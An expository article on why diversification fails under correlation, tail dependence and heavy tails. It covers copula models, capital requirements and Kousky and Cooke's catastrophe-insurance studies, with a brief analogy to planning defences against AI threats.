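# Tail dependence and the failure of diversification: the 2008 crisis, catastrophe insurance and defences against AI threats

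## Pooling, correlation and tail dependence

Diversification means spreading exposure over several risks so that a loss on one is unlikely to coincide with losses on the rest. Insurers cover houses in many towns, banks lend to many kinds of borrower, and investors hold shares in many companies. When losses arrive separately, good and bad results offset each other, so the average over a large group varies far less than the result of any one member. The protection is much weaker when severe losses arrive together, as American mortgage defaults did around 2008. Claims on several classes of insurance also arrived together when governments closed businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. People planning defences against AI threats face a similar problem, since several threats could strike in the same period and draw on the same people, money and equipment.

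### Why pooling works, and where it stops

A risk might cost its holder 100 in one year out of ten and nothing in the other nine. Those outcomes and their probabilities make up its marginal distribution, the probability distribution of one risk considered alone. The average annual loss is 10. The variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 30.

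The marginal distributions of two such risks do not determine how often both strike in the same year. If the risks are independent, both strike in 1% of years. Correlation measures the departure from independence. It is the covariance (the average product of the two risks' deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. If both risks strike in 2.8% of years, the covariance is 180 and the correlation is 180/900, or 0.2.

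Now let n holders of such risks pool them, so that each bears an equal share of the total. Each holder's loss becomes the average of n losses. Write s² for the variance of each risk and r for the correlation between any two, so that each pair has covariance rs². The variance of a sum is the sum of every variance and every covariance: n terms of s², and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore its variance by n²:

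Variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs²

Rearranged, this is rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. As the pool grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches rs². The variance cannot fall below rs², however many risks join, because r cannot exceed 1 and so the second term is never negative. For the risks above, the standard deviation of each member's share falls as follows.

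| Risks in the pool | Independent (r = 0) | Correlated (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| Without limit | 0 | 13.4 |

The first ten members of the correlated pool account for most of the reduction, and the next 990 take off only another 2.5. A pool of 100 of these correlated risks is as stable as a pool of 4.8 independent ones, and no pool of correlated risks like these, however large, can do better than five (1/r). Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a parallel result about forecasts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a group of information sources with dependent errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

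Real risks differ in size and in how closely they move together, but the variance of a pool still has a floor. In *Limits to diversification*, Krause derives the general result that the variance of an equally weighted portfolio converges to the average covariance between its members. Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, called this the "law of the average covariance" in a 1976 article, *Markowitz Revisited*. A large pool also cannot avoid the floor by finding risks that all offset one another. A variance cannot be negative, so the formula requires the common correlation r to be at least −1/(n − 1), or about −0.001 in a pool of 1,000.

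### From variance to capital

Variance increases as much from a surprisingly good year as from an equally surprising bad one, but only the bad one can bankrupt an insurer. Risk managers therefore look directly at the bad end of the distribution. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 equally likely outcomes for the coming year. The two worst are losses of $200 million each, the next three are $80 million each, the next five are $50 million each, and the eleventh-worst is $40 million.

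Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that the insurer has only a stated small probability of exceeding. At 1% it is 40 here, because losses exceed 40 in exactly ten of the thousand years; at 0.5% it is 50. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, which is 89 for the worst 1%. Only expected shortfall reflects the size of the most extreme losses. If the losses in the two worst years were 2,000 each instead of 200, neither VaR figure would change, but expected shortfall would rise to 449.

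Capital is the money a bank or insurer holds to absorb losses beyond those it expects. If this insurer expects to lose 6 in an average year and its premiums cover exactly that, it needs 44 of capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Kousky and Cooke (2009) set the requirement the same way in *The Unholy Trinity*, a paper on disaster insurance from the institute Resources for the Future. They choose a tolerable probability of insolvency and find the level that claims will exceed only with that probability. The insurer's premiums, existing assets and reinsurance must together cover claims up to that level. The European Union's Solvency II rules set the probability at 0.5%.

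Pooling lowers capital as well as variance, at least when the risks are independent. The average of 100 independent losses roughly follows a normal distribution, for which the 0.5% VaR is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. Each member of the independent pool in the table therefore needs about 2.58 × 3, or 8, of capital. The same calculation gives 35 for the correlated pool, but it relies on the normal approximation, which is not guaranteed to hold when risks are correlated.

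### What a correlation leaves open

Two pools of 100 risks show how far off the figure of 35 can be. In both, each risk still costs 100 in one year out of ten, and each pair of risks has a correlation of 0.2.

In the first pool, about 36% of years are bad seasons, in which each risk independently has a 28% chance of striking. No risk strikes in the other years. The average loss at the 0.5% level is about 38, so each member needs about 28 in capital.

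In the second pool, the risks are independent in 80% of years. In the other 20%, a single draw determines the outcome for all of them, with a one in ten chance of a loss. All 100 risks therefore produce losses together in 2% of years. The VaR at 0.5% is 100, the whole amount at stake, and each member needs 90 of capital.

The two pools have the same marginal distributions, correlations and variance of the average (187.2). Any given pair of risks also strikes together equally often in both pools, in 2.8% of years. An analyst who studied the risks two at a time, even with unlimited data, could not tell the pools apart, though one needs three times as much capital as the other.

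In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) collected mistakes of this kind and traced them to risk managers' habit of applying rules from the "elliptical world" outside it. In that world, which includes the normal distribution, the contours of equal probability are ellipses, and the marginal distributions and correlations determine the whole joint distribution. The first fallacy they list is the belief that marginal distributions and correlations always determine the joint distribution.

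Marginal distributions limit the possible correlations between two risks, so it is a second fallacy to assume that any value between −1 and 1 can occur. Suppose one risk occurs in 10% of years and another in 1%, and the rarer one occurs only in years when the more common one does. This is the strongest positive dependence the two can have, yet their correlation is only 0.30. A manager who reads 0.30 as "fairly weak" would miss that the rarer risk never occurs without the other. A stress test that assumes a correlation of 0.8 between these two risks describes an impossible situation.

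Lowering the correlation between two risks can raise the VaR of the combined position. Take two risks that each cost 100 in 0.9% of years. If they always strike together, the pair costs 200 in 0.9% of years and nothing otherwise, so its VaR at 1% is zero. If they are independent, at least one strikes in about 1.8% of years and the VaR is 100. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years ranks the two cases as most people would, at 180 for the risks that strike together and about 101 for the independent ones. VaR ranks them the other way partly because it does not reflect how large the losses beyond its threshold are.

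### Measuring coincidence in the extremes

A better question for anyone worried about joint disasters is how likely one risk is to be extreme, given that another already is. The upper tail-dependence coefficient answers it. Choose a probability q, and call the level that a risk stays below with probability q its q-quantile; the 0.99-quantile of annual flood damage is the damage that nature exceeds in one year out of 100. For two risks X and Y, the coefficient is

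λ = limit, as q goes to 1, of P(Y exceeds its q-quantile, given that X exceeds its q-quantile)

For independent risks, the conditional probability is 1 − q, which goes to zero as q approaches 1, so λ = 0. For risks that always reach their extremes together, λ = 1.

Kousky and Cooke use wind and flood damage in Florida as an example. A river can flood without high winds, and a windstorm can bring too little rain to cause a flood, but a severe hurricane brings both high winds and flooding. They ranked monthly wind and flood claims by county for 2002 to 2006 and plotted one set of ranks against the other, using wind payments from the state's own insurer and flood payments from the federal flood programme. The points cluster in the corner where both are high. This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. The data cover only five years, including the exceptional hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005,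 and the plot does not give a value for λ.

As a simplified example, suppose wind and flood damage are independent in 99% of years. In the other 1%, a severe hurricane pushes both above any level they reach in ordinary years, and the stronger the storm, the greater both are.

| Wind damage this bad comes once in | Chance of equally rare flood damage, if independent | Chance in the hurricane model |
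|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 18% |
| 20 years | 5% | 23% |
| 50 years | 2% | 51% |
| 100 years | 1% | 100% |

The rank correlation between annual wind damage and annual flood damage would be about 0.03 over the long run. A 25-year record has a 78% chance of including no severe hurricane, in which case it contains no evidence of the link.

Because λ is a limit, it describes losses that may be rarer than any a planner cares about, so it can also mislead. If the model is changed so that wind and flood damage vary independently within hurricane years, a one-in-100 wind year still always brings a one-in-100 flood year. But a one-in-10,000 wind year brings an equally rare flood year only 1% of the time, and λ is zero. For someone setting capital at the one-in-100 or one-in-200 level, the conditional probability at that level matters more than the limit.

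The tail dependence coefficient, λ, depends only on the ranks of losses, so restating them in another currency, or on any other scale that keeps their order, leaves it unchanged. It is determined by the copula, the function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution, and has no fixed relation to correlation. Kousky and Cooke note that two jointly normal risks have λ = 0 at every correlation below 1.

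### Heavy tails, tail dependence and contagion

Discussions of catastrophe often conflate heavy tails, tail dependence and contagion. A heavy tail is a property of a single risk. Kousky and Cooke use the working definition that the probability of a loss above x falls off like kx^(−α) for large x, where k is a constant and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the pooling formula, which requires a finite s², does not apply. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite.

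Pooling can fail even when risks are independent, if their tails are heavy enough. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds a large amount x is roughly kx^(−α), and n such risks are split equally among n holders. Each holder is exposed to n possible giant losses but bears only 1/n of each, so a single loss must exceed nx to cost the holder more than x. The chance of a holder losing more than x is therefore roughly n × k(nx)^(−α), which is n^(1−α) times the chance without pooling. With 100 holders, that chance falls to a hundredth of its original value if α = 2, but rises tenfold if α = 0.5.

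*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger statement for Pareto distributions, the standard heavy-tailed family, when their mean is infinite: the pooled loss is at least as likely as the single loss to exceed any level, not just very high ones. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then decline to pool. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work that extends the result to independent Pareto risks that are not identical. If independent, identically distributed losses instead have a finite mean, diversification makes their total less spread out, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains. Policy limits cap an insurer's payments, which restores the benefit of pooling once the pool is large relative to the limit.

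Losses can be tail dependent without having heavy tails. Taking the thousandth root of each loss makes the tails very thin but preserves the ranks, so λ stays the same. In the hurricane model, neither kind of damage causes the other. The dependence comes from a common factor, a shared condition that affects many risks at once.

Contagion means that one loss causes another. Catastrophe bonds pay investors interest and return their money unless a specified disaster occurs, and their sellers had presented them as unconnected with the stock market. Kousky and Cooke mention one that missed an interest payment because the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, not because of a storm.

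Analysts can seldom distinguish contagion from a common factor using loss data alone, because λ measures how often extremes coincide, whatever the cause. A single event often involves both. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was a common factor in that it directly damaged houses, vehicles, cargo and floating casinos. It also caused contagion through what insurers call demand surge. So many owners needed repairs at once that each damaged house made the others more expensive to repair. The two need different remedies. An insurer can limit its exposure to the common factor by writing less business on the same coast, but demand surge would raise its costs even if it had only one policy there. Reducing demand surge requires more builders and materials.

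## How copulas represent joint extremes

A copula supplies the information about joint losses that marginal distributions and correlations leave out. The mathematician Abe Sklar took the word from the Latin for "to join" and used it in 1959, when he published the theorem that underlies later work with copulas.

### Sklar's theorem

Write F₁(x) for the probability that risk 1 loses at most x. This function converts a loss into a number between 0 and 1 that measures how extreme the loss is for that risk. If F₁(x) = 0.99, for instance, risk 1 loses more than x in one year out of 100. Sklar's theorem states that for any joint distribution F of d risks there is a copula C such that

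F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Given the probability that each loss stays within its own limit, C returns the probability that they all do. Conversely, putting any d marginal distributions and any copula into the formula produces a valid joint distribution.

For two risks, C(0.99, 0.99) is the probability that neither has a one-in-100 year. It is 0.9801 if they are independent and 0.99 if their extremes always coincide. This small difference raises the probability that both have a one-in-100 year together, which is 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + C(0.99, 0.99), from 0.0001 to 0.01.

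Correlation, unlike a copula, depends on the marginal distributions. *Coping with Copulas* (Schmidt, 2006) gives a formula for the correlation of losses whose logarithms are normally distributed. If the logarithms have a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the losses have a correlation of 0.38. If the standard deviation rises to 2, the correlation of the losses falls to 0.12, although the copula is the same.

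The copula is unique when the marginal distributions are continuous. For risks that either strike or do not, like those in the earlier pools, the joint distribution of a pair fixes the copula at only one informative point, C(0.9, 0.9) = 0.828, the probability that neither strikes. Copulas with and without tail dependence can both have this value, so a record of whether events happened, without their sizes, is not enough to identify the right one. Discrete losses also make rank correlations depend on the marginal distributions, as *Finite mixture copulas for modeling dependence in longitudinal count data* (2024) shows.

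### Simulating joint losses

Analysts usually apply a copula through simulation. They draw dependent numbers between 0 and 1 from it, then convert each into a loss using that loss's marginal distribution. Suppose annual wind damage has an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 million. Flood damage is always at least $5 million and exceeds $x million with probability (5/x)², so its mean is also $10 million. With the Gaussian copula, which is the copula of the joint normal distribution, and r = 0.5, one simulated year goes as follows.

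1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1.
2. Make them dependent by setting x₁ = z₁ = 2 and x₂ = rz₁ + √(1 − r²)z₂ = 1.87.
3. Pass each through the standard normal distribution function. This gives u₁ = 0.977 and u₂ = 0.969, two dependent numbers from uniform distributions.
4. Find the loss at which each marginal distribution function reaches that value. Wind damage is −10 ln(1 − u₁), or $37.8 million, and flood damage is 5/√(1 − u₂), or $28.4 million.

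After many thousands of repetitions, the analyst adds up the losses in each simulated year and estimates Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall from these totals. Flood damage in this example has infinite variance, so its correlation with wind damage is undefined. The simulation still runs because the parameter r describes the normal numbers in step 2, not the losses.

For the Student-t copula, the analyst also draws ξ from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom (the sum of ν squared standard normal numbers), divides both x₁ and x₂ by √(ξ/ν), and uses the t distribution function in step 3. With ν = 4 and ξ = 1, the pair 2 and 1.87 doubles to 4 and 3.73, and the losses rise to $48.2 million and $49.7 million. ξ is 1 or less in about 9% of draws. Because both risks share ξ, a low value pushes both to extremes at once, in the same direction or in opposite ones.

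### Which tail each copula links

Two other common copulas have explicit formulas with a single parameter θ:

Gumbel: C(u₁, u₂) = exp{−[(−ln u₁)^θ + (−ln u₂)^θ]^(1/θ)}

Clayton: C(u₁, u₂) = (u₁^(−θ) + u₂^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), for θ above 0

The Gumbel and Clayton copulas can also be simulated by drawing a hidden random variable that all the risks share. In the Gumbel copula, this variable has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, and a very large value pushes every u towards 1. In the Clayton copula, a very small value pushes every u towards 0. The Gumbel copula therefore has upper tail dependence, with coefficient 2 − 2^(1/θ), and the Clayton copula has lower tail dependence, with coefficient 2^(−1/θ).

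For a fair comparison, the four copulas in the table below all have the same Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is the probability that two randomly chosen years rank the same way on both risks, minus the probability that they rank in opposite ways. Here it is 1/3, which corresponds to r = 0.5 for the Gaussian and t copulas, θ = 1.5 for the Gumbel and θ = 1 for the Clayton. The middle columns give the chance that one risk exceeds a level, given that the other does.

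| Copula | 95% level | 99% level | 99.5% level | Upper-tail limit | Lower-tail limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24.4% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 33.9% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Gumbel | 43.6% | 41.7% | 41.5% | 41.3% | 0 |
| Clayton | 9.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 50% |
| Independence (tau = 0) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The Clayton copula links low values much more strongly than high ones. Applied directly to losses, it makes quiet years tend to occur together but leaves disasters almost independent. Low values are the bad ones for investment returns, so there the same copula links the crashes. Replacing each u with 1 − u swaps the copula's low and high ends, so it is worth checking which end represents disaster in a given model.

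For the t copula, the tail-dependence coefficient is the same at both ends:

λ = 2·t(ν+1)[−√((ν+1)(1−r)/(1+r))]

Here t(ν+1) is the distribution function of the t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the expression under the root is 5 × 0.5/1.5 = 1.667, and its square root is 1.291. A t variable with five degrees of freedom falls below −1.291 with probability 0.127, and doubling that gives a coefficient of 0.253. With the same r, it falls to 0.08 when ν = 10, as the t copula approaches the Gaussian. It is positive even when r = 0 (0.076 for ν = 4), because the two risks still share ξ.

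For the Gaussian copula, the limit is zero at every correlation r below 1. Suppose r = 0.5 and x₁ is exactly 2.33, its one-in-100 level. Then x₂ has a mean of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so it must be at least 1.34 standard deviations above its mean to be as extreme as x₁. At the one-in-a-million level, x₁ is 4.75 and x₂ must be at least 2.74 standard deviations above its mean. This distance grows without bound as x₁ increases, so the probability that x₂ is as extreme as x₁ goes to zero.

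Under the Gaussian copula, though, the conditional probability goes to zero slowly. At the 99% level, both normal variables exceed 2.33 with probability 0.00129, and dividing by 0.01 gives the 12.9% in the table. Solvency II sets capital at the 99.5% level, which corresponds to a one-in-200 year. Two independent risks would both have such a year once in 40,000 years. Under the Gaussian copula this happens about 20 times as often, or once in 2,000 years, and under the t copula about once in 720. If the t copula is right, the Gaussian copula understates the chance of a joint one-in-200 year by a factor of 2.8.

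### When the correlation itself changes

Dependence between markets varies over time, and a record that mixes calm and turbulent periods can look tail dependent even if a Gaussian copula holds in each period. Manner and Segers (2009) explain in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* that, at a fixed extreme level, the conditional probability of a joint extreme rises at an increasing rate as the correlation r increases from 0 to 1. Periods of high correlation therefore add more joint extremes than periods of low correlation remove, so the average probability over time exceeds the probability at the average correlation.

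Suppose r is 0.1 in half of all years and 0.9 in the other half, so that it averages 0.5. The conditional probabilities at the 95%, 99% and 99.5% levels are then 35.6%, 28.1% and 25.9%. These are close to the t copula's figures in the table, and the 99% figure is more than double that of a Gaussian copula with r fixed at 0.5. The conditional probability still tends to zero in the limit, as it does for any mixture of Gaussian copulas with r below 1. The mixture and the t copula differ clearly only at levels far beyond ordinary experience, such as one in 10,000, where the mixture gives 18% and the t copula 26%. A thousand years of data would contain about ten one-in-100 years for each risk, far too few to distinguish the mixture's 28.1% from the t copula's 28.8%.

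Manner and Segers tested what happens when an analyst overlooks changes in correlation. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each from Gaussian copulas whose correlation drifted around an average of 0.5, then fitted t copulas with a constant correlation. In the version with the most volatile correlation, the fitted copulas overestimated the conditional probability at the 1% level, where there were data, by only 0.03, but in the limit they implied a tail-dependence coefficient of 0.30 on average, when the true value was zero.

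Manner and Segers found a similar result in real markets. For daily returns on the Dow Jones and Nasdaq indices from 1990 to 2000, a t copula with constant correlation had a tail dependence coefficient of 0.31. When they let the correlation vary, the best-fitting copula was effectively Gaussian and the coefficient was zero. The same happened in six of their eleven pairs of stock markets and currencies. They conclude that the Gaussian copula is more useful than its reputation suggests, if its correlation can change.

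They also argue that both kinds of model capture joint falls well at practical levels, but their market estimates support this less firmly than their simulations do. The estimated chance that the Nasdaq matches a once-a-century fall in the Dow is 32% with constant correlation and 13% with varying correlation. For monthly returns in Britain and the United States, constant correlation gives the lower estimate, 14% compared with 42%. Estimates of once-a-century falls from a few decades of data depend heavily on the model.

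Two models can give the same long-run frequency of joint losses and still lead to different decisions. In the example above, the chance that a one-in-200 loss on one risk comes with an equally rare loss on the other is 51% in a high-correlation year and 1% in a low-correlation year. Under the constant t copula, it is 28% every year. An insurer that could recognise a high-correlation year as it began would want more capital then than the t copula implies.

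### Objections to copulas, and the replies

Copulas were in wide use by the mid-2000s. The credit-rating agency Moody's modelled credit risk with Gaussian copulas and supplied the software to many financial institutions. In *Copulas*, a 2005 discussion paper, the probabilist Thomas Mikosch compared copulas to the emperor's new clothes and suspected that they appealed to people partly because anyone could learn the basics in ten minutes.

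Mikosch complains that analysts choose a copula family for mathematical convenience. The Gumbel and Clayton copulas both belong to the Archimedean class, whose joint distribution functions are simple transformations of those of independent variables, and he asks in what practical situation anyone would pick one to describe genuine dependence. Four copulas in the table have the same rank correlation, but their conditional probabilities at the 99.5% level range from 1% to 41%, so the choice of family matters a great deal. Schmidt largely accepts Mikosch's point and advises users to check in each application whether an Archimedean copula is a natural model.

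An analyst who gives up copulas still has to choose a dependence structure. Mikosch recommends using whatever multivariate distribution suits the problem, but by Sklar's theorem every such distribution contains a copula. An analyst who adopts the joint normal distribution has also adopted a tail-dependence coefficient of zero, perhaps without noticing. One published reply, *Discussion of ‘Copulas’* (2006), defends copulas as a way to separate dependence from the marginal distributions, though it does not reject Mikosch's overall verdict. An analyst can then hold the marginal distributions fixed and see how much the answer changes from one copula to another. Schmidt recommends copulas for stress tests for much the same reason. The defence is weaker when a firm needs a single capital figure, because a wide range of answers doesn't show which one to use.

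Mikosch also doubts that analysts can estimate copulas well. A portfolio of 200 shares has 19,900 pairwise correlations, but two years of trading provide about 500 daily observations. He acknowledges that fitting a joint normal distribution has the same problem, but a copula model also requires estimates of the marginal distributions, and errors in those carry over into the estimated dependence. A copula family with few parameters is easier to estimate, as Schmidt points out, but the choice of family then determines much of the tail. The standard t copula, for example, applies one ν and one shared shock to every risk in the portfolio, whether or not the same events affect them all. Estimating a tail-dependence coefficient for every pair does not solve this either. Mikosch shows that infinitely many joint distributions share any given set of pairwise coefficients.

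Manner and Segers partly answer his objection that copulas are static by letting the correlation follow a random process through time. But their model leaves out what causes the correlation to rise, and someone who wants to know whether a new policy would make extremes coincide less often needs a model of that cause. Schmidt agrees that it is always better to model the dependence through its underlying factors than to choose a copula arbitrarily, which he regards as a quick fix when time is short.

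Some copulas do model the cause of joint failures. In the Marshall–Olkin copula, each of two components fails when a shock of its own arrives or when a shared shock destroys both. If each component's own shock comes once in 25 years on average and the shared shock once in 100, the probability that both fail at the same moment is 0.01/(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 11%. Halving the rate of the shared shock lowers this to 6%. The t copula has no parameter for that rate, so an engineer using it would have to guess how the same change would affect r and ν.

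## Weak correlations and heavy tails in large pools

A correlation of 0.01 between two insurance policies is too small to notice in any realistic claims record, but in a pool of 10,000 policies it can nearly triple the premiums the insurer needs. Heavy tails can also weaken or reverse the benefit of pooling, even when the risks are independent.

### How weak correlations add up

Kousky and Cooke call small positive correlations between individual risks "micro-correlations". For example, El Niño links fires in Australia to floods in California, though the two seem unconnected. A short formula shows what happens when such risks are grouped.

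Take two separate groups of N risks. Each risk has variance s², and any two risks, whether in the same group or not, have covariance C. The covariance between the two group totals is the sum over all pairs with one member from each group. There are N² of these, so it comes to N²C. Each total has variance Ns² + N(N − 1)C, as in the derivation of the pooling floor. The correlation between the totals is therefore

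N²C / [Ns² + N(N − 1)C]

Dividing top and bottom by N² gives C / [s²/N + (1 − 1/N)C]. As N grows, s²/N tends to zero and the fraction tends to C/C = 1 for any positive C, however small. The correlation between the totals reaches one half when N is about 1/r, where r = C/s² is the correlation between two individual risks.

| Correlation between two risks | Between groups of 100 | Between groups of 1,000 | Between groups of 10,000 |
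|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A reinsurer that covers two large regional insurers may thus be much less diversified than it expects, even if the two share no customers or counties.

Kousky and Cooke looked for this effect in US flood insurance claims. They drew 500 random pairs of counties and found an average correlation of 0.04 between the two counties' claims. About 91% of the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. They then drew 500 random pairs of separate 100-county groups and correlated the group totals. The average correlation rose to 0.23, and with groups of 500 counties it was 0.71. When they replaced the claims with independent random numbers, grouping made practically no difference. Crop losses, which are more strongly correlated between individual counties, reached similar levels in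 groups of only 100.

The result is in the direction the formula predicts, but it is much smaller. With r at 0.04, the formula gives a correlation of 0.81 for groups of 100, compared with the observed 0.23. The observed figures fit the formula only if C is about 0.3% to 0.5% of the average variance. This is probably because a few counties have enormous claims in a few years. Those counties dominate the average variance, while an average of correlations gives every pair of counties equal weight. Using the average correlation in the formula would therefore badly overstate how fast the correlation between groups rises with their size.

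Some of the correlation may also come from the insurance programme rather than the weather. Kousky and Cooke divided claims by each county's income to allow for growth in exposure, but they did not adjust for the growing number of flood policies. The increase in policies would tend to raise claims everywhere at once.

### What a correlation of 0.01 costs

To show how correlation affects prices, Kousky and Cooke consider an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. The insurer wants at most a 0.5% chance that claims exceed premiums. If all claims are the same size, it expects 100 claims, with a variance of 99 × (1 + 9,999r), where r is the correlation between any two policies. The standard deviation is 10 claims if the policies are independent, 33 if r = 0.001 and 100 if r = 0.01. Under a normal approximation, premiums must cover the expected number of claims plus 2.58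 standard deviations, which is 1.26, 1.85 and 3.58 times the expected loss in these three cases.

The normal approximation works well for independent policies but poorly for the most correlated case, where the mean and standard deviation are both 100 and the approximation gives a 16% chance of a negative number of claims. The central limit theorem, which usually justifies the approximation, does not apply to policies that all respond to the same conditions, however many there are.

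A more realistic way to produce the same correlation is to let the loss rate vary from year to year. Each year, all 10,000 policies share one rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and they produce claims independently at that rate. With parameters a and b, the mean is a/(a + b) and the correlation between policies is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.01 require a = 0.99 and b = 98.01. In most years the rate is below 1%, but about once in 200 years it exceeds 5.2%. This raises the required multiple from 3.58 to about 5.3. For a correlation of 0.001, it rises from 1.85 to about 2.0.

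The error can also go the other way. Suppose the policies are independent in 99% of years, and in the other 1% a single draw decides the outcome for all of them. The correlation is again 0.01, but all 10,000 policies produce claims together only once in 10,000 years. An insurer with a 0.5% insolvency target doesn't need to hold capital for an event that rare, so the multiple is only about 1.3.

Kousky and Cooke also model who would buy insurance at these prices. They assume a homeowner with logarithmic utility who stands to lose the whole home, insures fully or not at all, and must pay the premium from other wealth. When the premium is 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance is worthwhile for people whose home makes up between 37.5% and 98.8% of their wealth. At 1.85 times, the range narrows to between 75.5% and 98.2%, and at 3.58 times nobody buys. Kousky and Cooke conclude that people who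 decline disaster insurance may be acting rationally, and that educating them about the risk would not increase demand.

This conclusion depends on their assumption that premiums alone must cover the losses in a one-in-200 year. An insurer can instead hold investors' capital and return it if the disaster does not happen. If investors require 10% a year for putting their capital at risk, the premium at a correlation of 0.01 falls from 3.58 to about 1.23 times the expected loss, or from 5.3 to 1.39 with the beta distribution. Many homeowners in the model would pay that. The insurer must still hold about ten times as much capital as it would for independent policies, so the market depends on investors' willingness to supply it. Kousky and Cooke note that American tax rules add to the cost, since insurers pay tax on the surplus they set aside for catastrophes and on what it earns.

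### How weak tail dependence can grow

Tail dependence can also increase as risks are grouped. In one of Kousky and Cooke's models, the losses share a hidden variable Λ, drawn each year from a gamma distribution with shape υ. Given Λ, the losses are independent and exponential with mean 1/Λ, so a low Λ raises the expected size of every loss. The correlation between two losses is 1/υ (for υ above 2) and their tail-dependence coefficient λ is 2^(−υ). For two separate groups of N losses each and a whole-number υ, λ is twice the chance of getting at least N + υ heads in 2N + υ − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With υ = 10, the values are as follows.

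| Losses in each group | Correlation between totals | Tail-dependence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 82% |

A single loss can be extreme because of chance factors that affect it alone. In a group of 1,000 losses, these factors mostly cancel out, so an extreme total nearly always means that Λ was very low. When Λ is very low, the other group's total is extreme too.

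If the losses are jointly normal, however, the totals are too, and their correlation is below 1 for any finite group, so λ stays at zero. Kousky and Cooke simulated the contrast using losses that each had a correlation of only 0.1 with a hidden variable. When a Gumbel copula linked the losses to that variable, totals of 40 losses had a correlation of 0.40 and their highest values clustered together. With another copula, which had no tail dependence, the correlation was also 0.40 but the highest values did not visibly cluster. Nor did they with the normal copula, which gave a correlation of 0.31.

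If two jointly normal risks have a correlation of 0.01, their one-in-200 years coincide about as rarely as those of independent risks. But the total losses of two groups of 1,000 such risks have a correlation of 0.91, and if one group has a one-in-200 year, the chance that the other does too is slightly above 50%. In real data, growing correlation can therefore look much like growing tail dependence. Kousky and Cooke plotted the monthly flood losses of two random groups of Florida counties against each other. The worst months coincided only weakly with five counties in each group and much more clearly with 30, but the plots cannot distinguish growing correlation from growing tail dependence.

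### When losses have infinite variance

Everything so far in this section assumes that s² is finite. For heavy-tailed losses with α below 2, s² is infinite and the ordinary central limit theorem fails. The total of many independent losses then approaches a stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent copies are added together. Its tail is as heavy as that of a single loss.

If α is between 1 and 2, pooling still reduces risk, but more slowly as the pool grows. The typical gap between the average of n losses and its expected value shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, pooling 100 losses reduces the gap by 78%, compared with 90% for losses with finite variance. The average of past claims converges just as slowly, so it is also a poor guide to the right premium.

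Estimating α directly is difficult. Kousky and Cooke applied the standard method, the Hill estimator, to US property damage from natural disasters between 1960 and 2007, and could not tell whether α was above or below 1. They suggest a simpler check, which starts by calculating how far, on average, losses above a given threshold exceed it. If the tail is heavy, this average excess rises with the threshold. The next step is to combine the losses at random into groups and repeat the calculation. If the variance is finite, the rise should soon disappear.

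The heavy tail disappeared for crop losses in groups of ten counties but remained for flood claims even in groups of 50, which suggests that flood claims have infinite variance. A heavy tail need not come from the hazard itself. Deaths from natural disasters per county were very heavy-tailed, but deaths per head of population were not, because the highest tolls came from disasters in populous counties. An insurer can reduce this kind of tail by limiting how much it covers in one place.

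### When pooling makes losses worse

If α is below 1, the exponent 1/α − 1 is positive, so pooling enlarges each holder's loss. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives this growth from the heavy-tailed version of the central limit theorem. In the earlier example with 100 holders and α = 0.5, the loss at any given high quantile becomes about 100 times as large.

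Published estimates of α below 1 are fairly common. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang list estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. Real losses cannot be infinite, because the world's money is limited, but Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better and that capping losses can make the results depend on the cap chosen. The estimates are uncertain. In a study of operational losses at banks, six of eight business lines had an estimated α below 1, but only two of those estimates were significantly below 1.

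The economist Rustam Ibragimov showed in 2005 that for independent stable losses with infinite mean, spreading a portfolio more evenly makes the total more dispersed. He extended the analysis to VaR in 2009, showing that for independent, symmetric stable losses with α below 1, holding a single risk minimises VaR at every confidence level above 50%. If α is above 1, an equal split minimises it. When α = 1, the losses follow a Cauchy distribution, and the average of any number of them has the same distribution as a single loss.

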